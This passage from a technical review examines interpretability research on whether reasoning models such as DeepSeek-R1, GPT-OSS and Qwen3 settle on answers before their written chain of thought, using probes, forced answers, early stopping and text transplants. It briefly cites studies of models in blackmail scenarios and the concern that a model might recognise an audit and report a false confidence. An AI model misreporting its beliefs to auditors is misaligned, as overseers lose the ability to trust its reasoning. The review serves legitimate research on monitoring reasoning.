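The MMLU and GPQA values differ sharply mainly for R1, whose MMLU value is about 35 times its GPQA value with the probe and 50 times with the forced answer. For GPT-OSS, the GPQA value is more than half the MMLU value.

R1 also had some information about the hard questions before it began to reason. At the start of its GPQA traces, the probe, the forced answer or both were right on roughly 60 percent of the questions. Two independent random guesses would include the right answer 44 percent of the time.

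### Smaller versions of R1

If difficulty drives the result, the same MMLU questions should produce less performative reasoning in weaker models, which find them harder. Boppana and colleagues tested this with four smaller, distilled models, which DeepSeek made by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on R1's output. The best probe's average accuracy rose with model size, from 55 to 64, 72 and 73 percent in the distilled models and 88 percent in R1. The smaller models also had a smaller gap between the probe and the reading model, particularly in the first half of the trace, which fits the prediction. In R1, the gap started larger but closed faster.

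The comparison is hard to interpret. A small gap can mean that the model hadn't reached its answer yet, or that the probe failed to detect the answer in the activations. Most of the probes on the 14-billion-parameter model failed, and those on the 32-billion-parameter model also varied erratically from layer to layer, which Boppana and colleagues attribute to possible training problems. The distilled models also differ from R1 in architecture and training as well as size. GPQA was so hard for the small models that they defaulted to particular answer letters, so the researchers left it out.

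### "Wait" and "Aha"

Reasoning models often write that they have made a mistake, noticed something new or want to reconsider. If these turns were just a habit of style, they should be as common when the model is sure of its answer as when it isn't. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark backtracking, realisations and reconsiderations in R1's MMLU traces. They classed 215 of the 522 traces as high-confidence, meaning that the probe gave its favoured option a probability of at least 90 percent from start to finish.

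DeepSeek-R1's high-confidence traces contained 0.020 turns per step, and its other traces contained 0.045. In a 50-step trace, that is about one turn compared with slightly more than two. GPT-OSS wrote more turns per step, but the ratio between the two groups was similar, at 0.053 to 0.096. Its high-confidence group contained 124 of 514 traces.

Boppana and colleagues conclude that the turns express real uncertainty. In their abstract they go further and say the turns appear "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, but the lower rate, 0.020, is still 44 percent of the higher one, 0.045. The difference between the groups may also come from the questions. A difficult question lowers the probe's confidence and gives the model more reasons to reconsider, so low confidence and turns would occur together even if no particular "Wait" marked a change of mind.

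A turn that reports a change of mind should occur close to the change, so timing is a more demanding test. Boppana and colleagues looked for shifts of at least 20 percentage points in the probability of the leading option from one step to the next, and checked whether a turn followed within ten steps. In R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as otherwise. In GPT-OSS's MMLU traces, a reconsideration followed in 59 percent of cases with a shift and 35 percent of cases without one, but turns also seemed to precede shifts in GPT-OSS. On GPQA, R1 showed no such pattern, and turns were less common after shifts in GPT-OSS. The results changed considerably with other window lengths and thresholds, and the researchers found no consistent relationship between shifts and turns.

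Even a close match in time would be hard to interpret, because the probe reads activations that depend on the text so far, including the word "Wait". A probe trained to predict the final answer could learn that this word makes a change of answer more likely, and lower its confidence for that reason alone.

### Stopping the reasoning early

If a model has nothing left to work out, stopping it should do little harm. Boppana and colleagues ended each trace as soon as the probe's confidence passed a threshold, took the probe's favoured option as the answer, and compared it with the correct one. At a threshold of 95 percent for R1, this saved two thirds of the tokens on MMLU:

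| Model and test | Tokens saved | Accuracy, as a share of accuracy with the full trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 26.1% | 98.2% |

The abstract mentions token savings of up to 80 percent on MMLU. A lower confidence threshold saves more tokens but lowers accuracy somewhat. With a threshold of 80 percent on GPQA, R1 wrote half as many tokens and kept 97 percent of its accuracy. The apparent improvement to 100.8 percent amounts to about one of the 157 questions in the GPQA test set.

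These savings show that the outcome was predictable, which is useful in practice whatever the model believed. They are weaker evidence that the remaining reasoning was pointless. On MMLU, R1 lost about three percent of its accuracy when stopped early, so the skipped text had sometimes corrected a mistake. Boppana and colleagues acknowledge that a model optimised only for accuracy may benefit from reasoning further when it is already confident. Such reasoning need not be a performance, just as someone who is 95 percent sure that the stove is off may still go back to check.

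### What the probe predicts

The researchers interpret the probe's output as the model's current belief, but they trained it to forecast the final answer. The answer a model favours now is usually a good guide to its final answer, but the forecast and the current belief will differ when the model changes its mind in a predictable way. In the coat example, if a model regularly favoured 150 euros before settling on 144, a good probe would predict 144 throughout and be wrong about the model's belief while it still favoured 150.

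One of Boppana and colleagues' examples suggests that their probe doesn't always predict the final answer in this way. The question asks what a print command does in Python 3. The probe first favoured option B, which would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90 percent as R1 went through the options. At step 38, R1 identified the difference between the versions and changed its answer, and the probe's prediction changed too. Until then, the probe had been tracking something closer to R1's current leaning than to its final answer. However, the probe could have picked up that leaning from the text so far, and the researchers chose the example to illustrate reasoning that affects the answer.

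In their contrasting example, about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe's confidence was above 90 percent from the first step. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe correctly predicted R1's answer, but this can't show whether R1 had already accepted that answer or only had what it needed to reach it.

It is also unclear whether the attention probe shows what the model believes "at that moment", because its prediction at step 50 may depend mostly on activations from the question or from step 2. Boppana and colleagues take the linear probe's failure to mean that the model updates its belief at particular tokens rather than carrying it along at every token. That is possible, and the model can also draw on earlier tokens. But the probe may combine information that the model never combined.

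The probe is small. It only takes a weighted average and compares the result with four fixed lists of numbers, so it could hardly solve a chemistry problem on its own. The researchers also trained an identical probe on random labels, and it did no better than chance on new questions. This control adds little, because any classifier trained on random labels would do no better than chance on new questions, even one large enough to answer them itself.

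A probe can also pick up what the model is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained two probes at the same positions, one to predict the final answer and the other to predict the next candidate the text would name. They began with an artificial logic task, probing the token just before the trace first named a wrong candidate, provided it had not yet named the right one. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, the next-candidate probe was right 96.6 percent of the time, compared with 23.4 percent by chance. The final-answer probe was right 22.1 percent of the time, close to its chance level of 18.6 percent.

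In the same task, the probe could not detect the final answer sixteen tokens before the conclusion first named it. Its accuracy reached 39 percent four tokens before and 86 percent one token before. The 86 percent figure may reflect detection of the next word rather than a decision the model had made.

However, this explanation doesn't account for the MMLU results. Han and colleagues repeated the comparison on MMLU with Qwen3-8B and an attention probe over the whole prefix, looking only at positions where the next option mentioned was not the final answer. The baseline was to always guess the most common letter. The probe for the next letter beat this baseline by 23 percentage points, and the probe for the final answer beat it by 63. Even before the trace had mentioned any option letter, the final-answer probe was 40 points ahead. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, this probe predicted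 the model's wrong answer 79.8 percent of the time and the correct answer only 11.5 percent. So the probe wasn't merely recognising which option was true, a possibility that is hard to rule out when a model gets most questions right.

Han and colleagues could not say why the order reversed, because the model, the task, the positions and the probe had all changed. Their attempt to vary model and task separately failed because some probes did not train properly. They also tested the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 with a probe that used only the last 64 tokens. A quarter of the way through the trace, it was right 29.4 percent of the time, compared with 26.7 percent for always choosing the most common letter. Boppana and colleagues' probe, which uses the whole prefix, averaged 64 percent on the same model over the full length of its traces. The two results are not directly comparable, but they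 are what one would expect if much of the early information about the answer is in tokens far before the cut.

### One readout may abstain and the other may not

The comparison between forced answers and the reading model is uneven because a forced answer must be one of four letters, while the reading model may reply "N/A". An "N/A" never matches the final answer, so it counts as an error unless the scoring excludes it.

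If a model has no leaning on 100 questions halfway through its reasoning, its forced answers will still match its final ones about 25 times by chance. A perfect reading model would reply "N/A" every time and score zero. The two methods would then differ by 25 percentage points even though the text hid nothing. The same problem affects the slopes, because the reading model's score rises as it stops abstaining.

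Luck can't explain the early scores on MMLU, which are far above 25 percent. But the imbalance still matters on easy questions, because a model that has not settled on anything may be able to retrieve the answer whenever someone asks. It might then get 95 of 100 forced answers right, while a careful reader of its unfinished traces would score zero. On hard questions, the same model could not produce the answer on demand, so the gap would be small. Boppana and colleagues found this same pattern, which could therefore come from answers the model constructs only when asked.

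Without the "N/A" reply, Gemini's own knowledge would influence its guesses, but researchers could measure how often it guesses the reasoning model's final answer from the question alone, and then how much the trace improves its guesses. Alternatively, they could let the reasoning model reply that it is undecided, much as pollsters offer a "don't know" option. They could also count a forced answer only when its probability exceeds some threshold, which would remove lucky guesses but not confident answers constructed on the spot.

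Choosing the forcing prompts that most often produced a letter immediately works in the same direction. It excludes prompts after which a model would have kept reasoning, and continuing may be the only way it can show that it hasn't settled on an answer. Even the end-of-thinking token does not reliably stop a model from reasoning.

### Off-policy answers in the distilled models

The problem with forced answers appears most clearly in the distilled models. As their traces progressed, the probes predicted the final answer more accurately, but the forced answers generally did not. In the models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the probe was more accurate than the forced answer throughout. In those with 14 and 32 billion, the two were about equally accurate in the first half of the trace, and then the forced answers became less accurate.

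If forced answers reported a belief, they should match the final answer more often as the model gets closer to giving it. A fall in agreement would make sense if the model regularly abandoned its eventual answer before returning to it, but then the probe's steady improvement would be surprising.

Boppana and colleagues suggest that cutting off the reasoning makes the small models write off-policy. *Thought Branches* (2025) uses the term for inserted sentences that the model would not plausibly have written after the preceding text. In its experiments on blackmail and whistleblowing scenarios, inserting handwritten sentences, or sentences copied from other traces, into models' reasoning had almost no effect on what the models did. A model's response to text it would not have written may therefore be a poor guide to how its own text affects it.

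An end-of-thinking token in the middle of an argument is off-policy in this sense. The model learned to write the token only when its reasoning was done, so when the token follows an unfinished argument, the model has to answer from a kind of text it has rarely or never seen. A large model may handle this better than a small one, which would explain why the problem appears in the distilled models and not in R1. The forcing prompt may also suit R1 better, and nobody has tested which explanation is right.

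Boppana and colleagues' further explanation for the 14-billion-parameter model is that its forced answers may depend too heavily on the calculation in progress and give a plausible answer instead of the true belief that, in their view, the probe predicts. For instance, a model that is checking option C might answer C because that is the option it is checking. Their explanation thus allows that forced answers are sometimes constructed when the model is asked and don't report an earlier opinion. If the cause is where the reasoning is cut off, the problem could also affect large models on questions where they go through the options one at a time.

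### Agreement between different instruments

The forcing prompt can't explain the whole contrast between easy and hard questions, because the probe shows the contrast too. The probe adds no text, so neither a stop signal nor the wording of a prompt can influence it. The forced answer needs no training on final answers, so its accuracy can't come from what a classifier learned from them. For R1 on MMLU, the forced answer predicted the final answer better than the trained probe when the two disagreed at the start of the trace. For GPT-OSS on MMLU, the probe did better. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, agreement between them is more informative than agreement between two versions of the same test.

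The probes are also fairly well calibrated. When a calibrated probe gives its favoured option 80 percent, that option is right about 80 percent of the time. R1's probes came close to this on both tests, even though their training data came only from MMLU. GPT-OSS's probe was too confident on GPQA. Good calibration makes it unlikely that a probe relies only on a few crude cues, but it measures how often predictions come true, not how strongly the model believes an answer. A waiter's predictions of what a regular customer will order may be perfectly calibrated before she has opened the menu, but they don't measure her degree of belief in anything.

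Together, the two methods are good evidence that R1 has information about its answer to many easy questions before anyone interrupts it. This isn't very surprising, since reading the question in the prompt may have been enough to make the answer available. It is still unclear whether R1 had settled on that answer, in a way that guided the rest of its reasoning, or could merely produce it when needed.

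A probe can read information that differs from the answer the model would currently give. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) raises this objection to inferring commitment from Boppana and colleagues' early predictions. In its experiments, probes could read information about the carries in a calculation from the prompt onwards, but directly elicited answers changed a good deal during the reasoning and usually became stably correct only near the end. Carries are only used to work out an answer, so this case differs from one in which a probe reads the answer itself. On MMLU, R1's forced answers were also accurate early, which counts against such a mismatch there.

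Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used another readout, the logit lens, on nine models and seven sets of questions. They treated a model as committed once the lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3, and checked whether the text had already stated that answer. The two matched on 61.9 percent of steps. Of the mismatches that their detectors flagged, 58.0 percent were cases where the text continued but the lens reading hardly changed. These cases were the largest category on both easy and hard tests, so the study doesn't reproduce the clear contrast found in R1. The measure also tracks the correct answer rather than the model's own, so it would miss a firm commitment to a wrong answer.

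Li and colleagues then replaced the text at such steps with other text, and accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points. This could be because the models had already settled on their answers, or because they could still get the answers from the question and the rest of the trace.

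## Answers forced after every step, in Qwen3 and in a grid-world agent

Boppana and colleagues compared how fast their readouts improved on average over many traces. An average can't show when a particular trace reached its answer or how often the answer changed before then. Datta and colleagues forced an answer after every sentence and tracked how it changed within each trace. They tested four Qwen3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS.

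### Switches, flips and smoothing

Suppose a trace of six sentences yields the forced answers C, B, C, C, D, D, D, where the first C is the answer without any reasoning. The answer changes three times. Datta and colleagues locate the last change with the index

t* = the largest i for which Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁,

which is 3 here, because A₃ is C and A₄ is D. The settling point comes one step later, at 4. If the answer never changes, they set t* to −1.

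The B in this sequence is a transient flip, meaning that the answer leaves C and soon returns to it. Datta and colleagues count a change as a flip if the original answer returns after at most three deviating answers. The move to D isn't a flip, because the answer never returns to C.

To remove the flips, they apply a rule called hold-for-k smoothing. It accepts a new answer only once the model has given it k times in a row, and repeats the last accepted answer until then. With k = 3 and C as the starting value, the rule gives:

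| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | C | B | C | C | D | D | D |
| After smoothing | C | C | C | C | C | C | D |

Only one switch remains, and it appears two steps late because the rule uses only past answers, so that a program can apply it while the model is still reasoning. The rule can also miss a switch entirely. If the model had moved to D only in the last two steps, the smoothed sequence would be C throughout, and the trace would be counted as having no change of answer even though the model ended on D.

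### How often the answer changed

Datta and colleagues used four tasks. The models answered 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, which the researchers had cut down to four options, and 500 mathematics problems whose answer is a single token. They also wrote 1,000 search queries and chose a tool from a list in response to 1,000 requests. Two search queries counted as the same answer if their numerical representations had a similarity of at least 0.9. The results for Qwen3-4B, before and after smoothing, were:

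| Task | Answer never changed | Switches per trace | Transient flips per trace | Tokens after the last switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% → 67.0% | 3.59 → 0.61 | 2.02 | 555 → 867 |
| Numerical answer | 19.4% → 23.5% | 7.15 → 1.64 | 3.40 | 847 → 1,193 |
| Search query | 53.5% → 63.0% | 0.85 → 0.41 | 0.26 | 148 → 107 |
| Tool selection | 97.7% → 98.8% | 0.21 → 0.02 | 0.14 | 647 → 856 |

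Datta and colleagues summarise these results by saying that the answer changed in only 32 percent of queries, and that the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last switch. Both numbers appear to come from the smoothed trajectories. If every query has equal weight, the answer changed in 31 percent of them with smoothing and 37 percent without it. Averaged over the four tasks, the number of tokens after the last switch is 756 with smoothing and 549 without it.

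The 32 percent also combines very different tasks. Even after smoothing, the answer changed on 76.5 percent of the numerical problems but on only 1.2 percent of the tool requests. The token counts must exclude traces in which the answer never switched. If they were included, nearly all the reasoning in tool selection would count as coming after the last switch, but Datta and colleagues put that share at 41 percent before smoothing. The 856 tokens for tool selection therefore come from about a dozen traces, yet they make up a quarter of the overall average.

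The claim in the paper's title, that models decide early and explain later, fits tool selection well. When a user asks for tomorrow's weather and the list includes a weather tool, the model has little to decide. The claim fits the other tasks less well. In the multiple-choice traces with at least one switch, 43 percent of the tokens came after the last switch, even with smoothing, so the answer typically settled somewhat past the middle. Without any reasoning, Qwen3-4B lost 14.6 percentage points of accuracy on multiple choice and 60.3 on the numerical problems, so it can't have decided most of the numerical problems before it began reasoning.

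### Changes of mind or noise

Averaged over all the models, traces contained roughly 1.6 transient flips on the multiple-choice tasks and 4.6 on the numerical tasks. Random sampling can't have caused these flips, because Datta and colleagues recorded the most probable answer on these tasks, so forcing an answer again at the same prefix would produce the same answer.

A flip can still reflect only a small change in the model's leaning. If a model gives C 41 percent and B 40 percent, the next sentence may reverse their order. A flip can also follow the topic of the last sentence, as Boppana and colleagues suspected of forced answers in a distilled model. Datta and colleagues attribute the flips to such fluctuations and to sensitivity to nearby text.

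Without some smoothing, a few such flips would largely determine the settling point. If three flips are scattered at random over a trace, the last falls, on average, three quarters of the way through. A model that favoured the same answer from the beginning would then seem to settle only at that point.

But smoothing assumes that a brief change isn't a real one. Someone who is persuaded by an argument for B and spots the flaw two sentences later has changed her mind twice, and hold-for-3 smoothing would delete both changes. The rule also counts all sentences equally, though three sentences may be "Wait. No. That's wrong." in one trace and most of a derivation in another.

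The probabilities would help to separate these cases. A flip in which B rises from 5 to 85 percent and falls back is unlikely to be a near tie, though B could still have risen only because the reasoning had just mentioned it. Researchers could test for that by checking whether B becomes the answer mainly after sentences that mention B, including those that argue against it.

### Agreement without an early decision

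As on Lanham and colleagues' school science questions, accuracy alone can make the answer without reasoning match the final one. Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time without reasoning and 90 percent with it, each question has four options, and wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong ones. If the two attempts are independent, they agree with probability

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 1/3 ≈ 0.73.

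Nearly all of this agreement comes from both attempts being right. An unchanged trajectory is a stricter test, because every answer in between must match too. But the model can often solve the question on the spot, so even this agreement isn't good evidence that it decided once and kept to its decision.

Shared errors are a better test of whether the early and late attempts are independent. In the same example, both attempts fail on 2 of 100 questions, and they give the same wrong answer on fewer than one, on average. If a model instead gave the same wrong answer early and late on 8 of the 10 questions it finally got wrong, the attempts would not be independent. Even then, the model could have made the same mistake twice, for example by confusing two chemical terms each time it worked the question out, rather than deciding early and keeping its answer.

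Researchers could test for this by comparing the forced answer halfway through a trace with that trace's final answer and with the final answer of a new trace on the same question. If the forced answer predicts both equally well, it reflects how the model generally answers the question rather than a decision reached in that trace.

Datta and colleagues don't break down their results this way, but their figures for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, allow a partial breakdown. Accuracy was only 5.2 percent, yet 39.2 percent of the unsmoothed trajectories never changed, so the model must have given the same wrong answer from start to finish on at least 34 percent of the questions. Those answers can't have agreed because they were correct, but they could have agreed because the model habitually falls back on a particular letter or number. The results don't show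 how often that happened.

On AIME 2026 competition mathematics problems, by contrast, the answer never changed in 27.2 percent of trajectories, and only 16 percent of the tokens came after the last change, or 33 percent with smoothing. Datta and colleagues say their pattern persists on harder tests, but for these problems it would be as accurate to say that the answer usually settled late.

### Stopping at a predicted settling point

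To stop a trace near its settling point, Datta and colleagues used their probe for whether the current forced answer is already the final one, a linear probe on the last token of each sentence. They compared this with stopping at random, using Qwen3-4B:

| Task and stopping rule | Tokens saved per query | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, probe | 483 | 1.4 |
| Multiple choice, random | 513 | 4.5 |
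| Numerical answer, probe | 836 | 2.6 |
| Numerical answer, random | 952 | 21.8 |

A single probe trained on all four tasks did about as well at modest savings, which Datta and colleagues take as a sign that the tasks share a signal. It did worse on numerical problems when it stopped earlier. The main text reports a loss of roughly 4 percent for savings of 1,000 tokens, but the appendix results show a loss of 19.2 points at 1,048 tokens.

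The probe clearly beats random stopping, so the activations contain some information about whether the answer will still change. That information may be fairly simple. Later sentences in a trace are more likely to come after the answer's last change, so the probe could do well partly by estimating how far the reasoning has progressed. Datta and colleagues did not test a rule based only on the amount of text written so far.

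### An agent choosing its next move

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* applies the same method to decisions instead of exam questions. GPT-OSS with 20 billion parameters must collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal on a 9 by 9 map with walls, drawn in text. At each turn it reasons and then moves left, right, up or down. Its prompt includes the current map and whether it holds the key, but not its earlier moves.

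The researchers analysed 1,276 such decisions, with a median of 1,480 reasoning tokens. They forced the agent to choose a move at up to 80 points in the reasoning for each decision, usually 20 tokens apart, and converted the scores of the four moves into probabilities. The agent's eventual move had an average probability of 35 percent in the first tenth of the trace and 92 percent in the last quarter. The most probable move changed six times on average before it settled, at a median of 49 percent of the way through the trace.

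Some of the early settling may come from a default toward going right, which would make the model seem to decide early whenever that was the correct move. With no reasoning, the model gave its eventual move an average probability of 66 percent if that move was to go right, 37 percent if it was to go left, and 14 percent if it was to go up or down. Decisions to go right also settled earliest, at 0.39 of the trace, and decisions to go down settled latest, at 0.61.

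The forced choice seemed to settle well before the agent reached a conclusion in its text, but the researchers' definition of a conclusion tends to place it late. They looked for the sentence in which the agent concluded in favour of its eventual move, and found such a sentence in 753 decisions. In all but one of these, the forced choice had settled earlier, with a median lead of 523 tokens. But a sentence didn't count if a later one mentioned a different move, so an agent that wrote "I should go up" and then checked whether going left was better was not yet counted as having concluded. The first candidate move appeared much sooner, at a median of 30 percent of the way through the trace, and only 37 percent of decisions settled before any move had appeared.

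To test whether the forced answer simply repeats a move from the text, the researchers repeated the analysis on the 35,379 prefixes that came before the first mention of a candidate move. The probability of the eventual move still rose from 35 to 92 percent. This is good evidence against copying, but the model could still be inferring the move from the text. For example, if the text places the agent two cells to the left of the key with nothing in between, it implies the move without naming it. The rise may also partly reflect a change in which traces are included, because only unusual ones still mention no move towards the end.

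What the model writes after the settling point is also evidence about whether it had decided by then. The researchers had GPT-OSS classify the sentences from 1,004 decisions. Before the settling point, 68 percent described or reconstructed the map and 25 percent worked on the solution. Afterwards, the figures were 29 and 45 percent. So the forced choice typically stopped changing around the time the model had reconstructed the map, and much of the explicit problem-solving came later. The forced choice may therefore reflect a solution the model had already found internally, or one it constructed on demand.

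### Changed choices, unchanged reports

For 46 of the decisions, the researchers also asked the model at each sentence, in separate branches, whether there was a wall on each of the four sides, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. If a switch in the forced choice came from correcting a mistaken belief about the map, some of these reports should change at the same time. At least one report changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong in only 14 of the 682 switches. In 66 of the 161 switches from a good move to a worse one, all six reports were right both before and after.

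The switches could still reflect reasoning, since planning a route involves more than knowing the neighbouring cells. But they didn't correct mistakes about the simplest facts on which the move depends. In three other decisions, the agent walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked, that the way was blocked. The researchers warn that a separate question may bring out information the model didn't use in its decision, and this warning also applies to forced choices.

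### Reasoning moved from one decision to another

To find out what the forced choice depends on, the researchers combined the map from decision A with about the first 10, 50 or 90 percent of the reasoning from decision B, in which the agent had made a different move. They then forced a choice. Over 396 such pairs, B's move received an average of 60 to 67 percent and A's move 13 to 17 percent, depending on how much of B's reasoning they included. Adding an instruction to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed the choice in only 5.8 percent of cases.

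A model's activations depend only on the text so far, so a "private" state can only be information in the activations that a reader couldn't get from the words. In the transplant, B's words come after A's map and the model computes new activations for them, which removes anything it had worked out about B's map but not written down. The forced choice still follows B, so the written words are enough to produce it.

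When the map and the reasoning favoured different moves, the forced choice usually followed the reasoning, but the map still had some influence. At the latest cut, the choice matched the reasoning in 68.9 percent of these mismatched pairs, compared with 98.5 percent of the pairs where both favoured the same move. In an untampered trace, the map and the reasoning normally agree and the model can use both, so the experiment doesn't show that the choice there depends only on the written reasoning.

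At the earliest cut, B's move received about 60 percent, while the eventual move averaged 35 percent over the first tenth of the ordinary traces. This is puzzling, because the transplanted openings should carry no more information than the original ones. The transplant sample may have contained more decisions in which the model leaned toward a move early, or more in which the move was its default.

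The researchers also inserted their sentence in favour of the model's second choice after 240 prefixes. When the eventual move had a probability below 70 percent, the forced choice always switched to the suggested move. When that probability was at least 95 percent, the choice still switched 62.5 percent of the time. These figures exclude cases where the agent eventually made the suggested move.

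The neutral control sentence changed the choice 9.6 percent of the time. In the ordinary traces, the answer changed between one prefix and the next 13.3 percent of the time in the first tenth of the trace and 1.9 percent in the last. These rates are only loosely comparable, because the researchers chose the 240 prefixes to cover all levels of confidence evenly. Still, since a sentence without relevant content can change the answer, many of the switches in ordinary traces may be noise rather than changes of mind.

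Editing the activations had much less effect than editing the text. The researchers edited activations at the last 12 reasoning tokens before the forced choice, where a readout predicted fairly well how decisive the model was (a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used the length of the trace). Adding a pattern associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 percent of cases, as often as adding a random pattern of the same strength. Replacing all the activations for these tokens in one layer with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8 percent of cases.

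These results don't show that forced choices depend on text rather than internal states. Changing the text changes the activations at every new token and in every layer, whereas the activation edits affected at most 12 tokens in one layer and left the rest of the trace available to the model. The researchers also had no edit known to work on this model, so they can't tell whether the model didn't use the information or their methods were too weak.

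### One model's reasoning, another model's answer

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reports a related test, in which one model answers from another model's reasoning. It uses Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose developers also released versions from earlier stages of training. An early version, trained on example answers, and the final version, which had also gone through reinforcement learning, each wrote out their reasoning for 100 additions of two- or four-digit numbers. Both versions then had to answer from both sets of traces:

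| Version that answers | Version that wrote the reasoning | Correct after two thirds of the reasoning | Correct after all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Early | 19% | 89% |
| Early | Final | 22% | 96% |
| Final | Early | 20% | 91% |
| Final | Final | 17% | 95% |

If forced answers reflected something a model had worked out but not written down, each version should answer more accurately from its own reasoning than the other version does from the same text. There is no sign of this. Given two thirds of the final version's reasoning, the final version was right 17 percent of the time and the early version 22 percent. However, the two versions are closely related and might reconstruct much the same internal state from the same words. Checking whether they also give the same wrong answers would be a sharper test.

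Without any reasoning, the two versions got 99 and 98 percent of these sums right, so interrupting them two thirds of the way through made them fail at problems they could solve immediately. A larger analysis of four- and six-digit sums found the same U shape among traces that ended correctly. Forced answers were often right before the reasoning began, became much worse after the first few steps, and recovered near the end.

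The model probably hasn't forgotten the sum. A request for the answer partway through a calculation may draw out a column total or another partial result instead. The study gives a similar explanation and warns against reading the dip as the loss of a known answer. The dip also makes the settling point late, even if the model had the right answer from the start. Some of the late settling on Datta and colleagues' numerical problems could have the same cause.

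In ten cases, the early version had written a trace that ended in a wrong answer, although both versions could solve the problem without reasoning. Given the complete wrong trace, the early version repeated the mistake all ten times and the final version seven times. When a version repeated the mistake, it clearly followed the trace rather than giving the correct answer it could reach without one.

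### Attempts to track beliefs on research forums

In 2025, several researchers posted on AI safety forums about their attempts to follow a model's beliefs through its reasoning. In *How LLM Beliefs Change During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Sondej, Kašpárek and colleagues (2025) used logic problems to try to find out which parts of the reasoning influence the answer and which merely sound plausible. They cut the reasoning short and asked the model how confident it was in the final answer. *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* objects that a model could realise it was being audited and report a plausible confidence instead of its real one. Even an honest model could come up with its stated confidence only when asked.

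To avoid asking the model for its answer, that post's author trained probes on Google's Gemma 3 27B to predict the correct option from the activations at a single token. The author used 500 MMLU-Pro questions, each cut down to two options. The traces averaged 260 tokens, and the probes stayed near chance until the last 40. The author concluded that the model computes its answer very late, but also suggested trying a probe that could draw on the whole trace. Boppana and colleagues' attention probe does this, and it succeeded on R1 where their single-token probe had failed, so the near-chance results may be due more to the probe than to Gemma.

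Sosis studied older Qwen1.5 models, which had no special training in reasoning, on simple arithmetic questions with three options. When a trace had ended in the right answer, fresh continuations from any point in it almost always did too, except in the smallest model. Forced answers were much less accurate. Even 60 to 80 percent of the way through, they were hardly better than at the start, and they improved only at the end, where the text usually stated the result. Forced answers in these traces therefore mostly measured how much of the solution the model had already written.

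Sosis also trained probes to predict the forced answers themselves, since a model's final answer is a poor guide to what it believed before changing its mind. Early in the traces, the probe's readings fell into two groups, which later merged, as if the model had settled on an answer. But the probes had learned the models' bias toward certain letters, which was stronger in small models and favored different letters depending on the sentence after which Sosis interrupted them. Once Sosis balanced the letters in the training data, the two groups largely disappeared.

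## Answers decoded and steered before the reasoning starts

Sosis's probes had partly learned the models' preference for certain letters. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (also titled *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*), Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) guarded against this by shuffling the options and training their probe on whether the chosen option meant yes or no, not on its letter. They tried to decode the model's answer from its activations before it had written any reasoning, then steered the activations toward the opposite answer to see whether the model would give it.

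### The last token before the reasoning

The five models, from the Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families, had 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and no special training in long reasoning. The prompt contained four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The four tasks were yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima; whether a statement about sport is plausible; whether an action is socially acceptable; and whether a conclusion follows from a short description, for example of books on a shelf.

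The last token before the reasoning is the colon. For each layer, Cox and colleagues averaged the activations at the colon over the training questions that the model went on to answer with yes, and separately over those it answered with no. The probe is the difference between the two averages, and a new question with activations x gets the cosine of the angle between x and this difference as its score:

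w = μ_yes − μ_no,

s = (x · w) / (|x| |w|).

They report the AUC, which is the chance that a random question from the yes group scores higher than a random one from the no group. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the range of AUC values over the five models, and averages for the other columns:

| Task | AUC of the best probe | Accuracy gained by reasoning, in points | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
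|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 1.2 | 7% | 68% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 | 1% | 18% |
| Sport | 0.808–0.961 | 9.4 | 24% | 36% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 9.7 | 6% | 32% |

The probe could predict the model's answers even when they were wrong. On anachronisms, the smallest Qwen model was right only 67 percent of the time after reasoning, but the probe still separated its yes and no answers almost perfectly. If the errors were spread evenly over both answers, a probe that detected only the correct answer would have had an AUC of about 0.67.

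An answer that is easy to decode in advance can still be easy to overturn. For the last column, GPT-5 made small edits to the model's reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. This changed 68 percent of the answers about anachronisms, which the probes predicted almost perfectly. Cox and colleagues suggest that the models form an answer early but change it when the reasoning points the other way.

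The probe did worst on logical deduction, and the researchers infer that the models work out those answers while they reason. But in the removal test, which replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and the words that introduce the answer, the models still gave their original answer to about 94 percent of the logic questions. The test used only 50 questions per model, all of which the model had originally got right. Still, it suggests that an answer can be available as soon as someone asks for it and yet be hard to read from the activations beforehand. This would happen if the model constructs the answer when asked, though a probe this simple could also miss an answer encoded in a more complicated way.

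### Did the probe work out the answer itself?

Activations retain much of the information in the question. A flexible enough classifier could learn to derive the answer from this information even if the model never did. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, still presents that check as the baseline for judging a probe.

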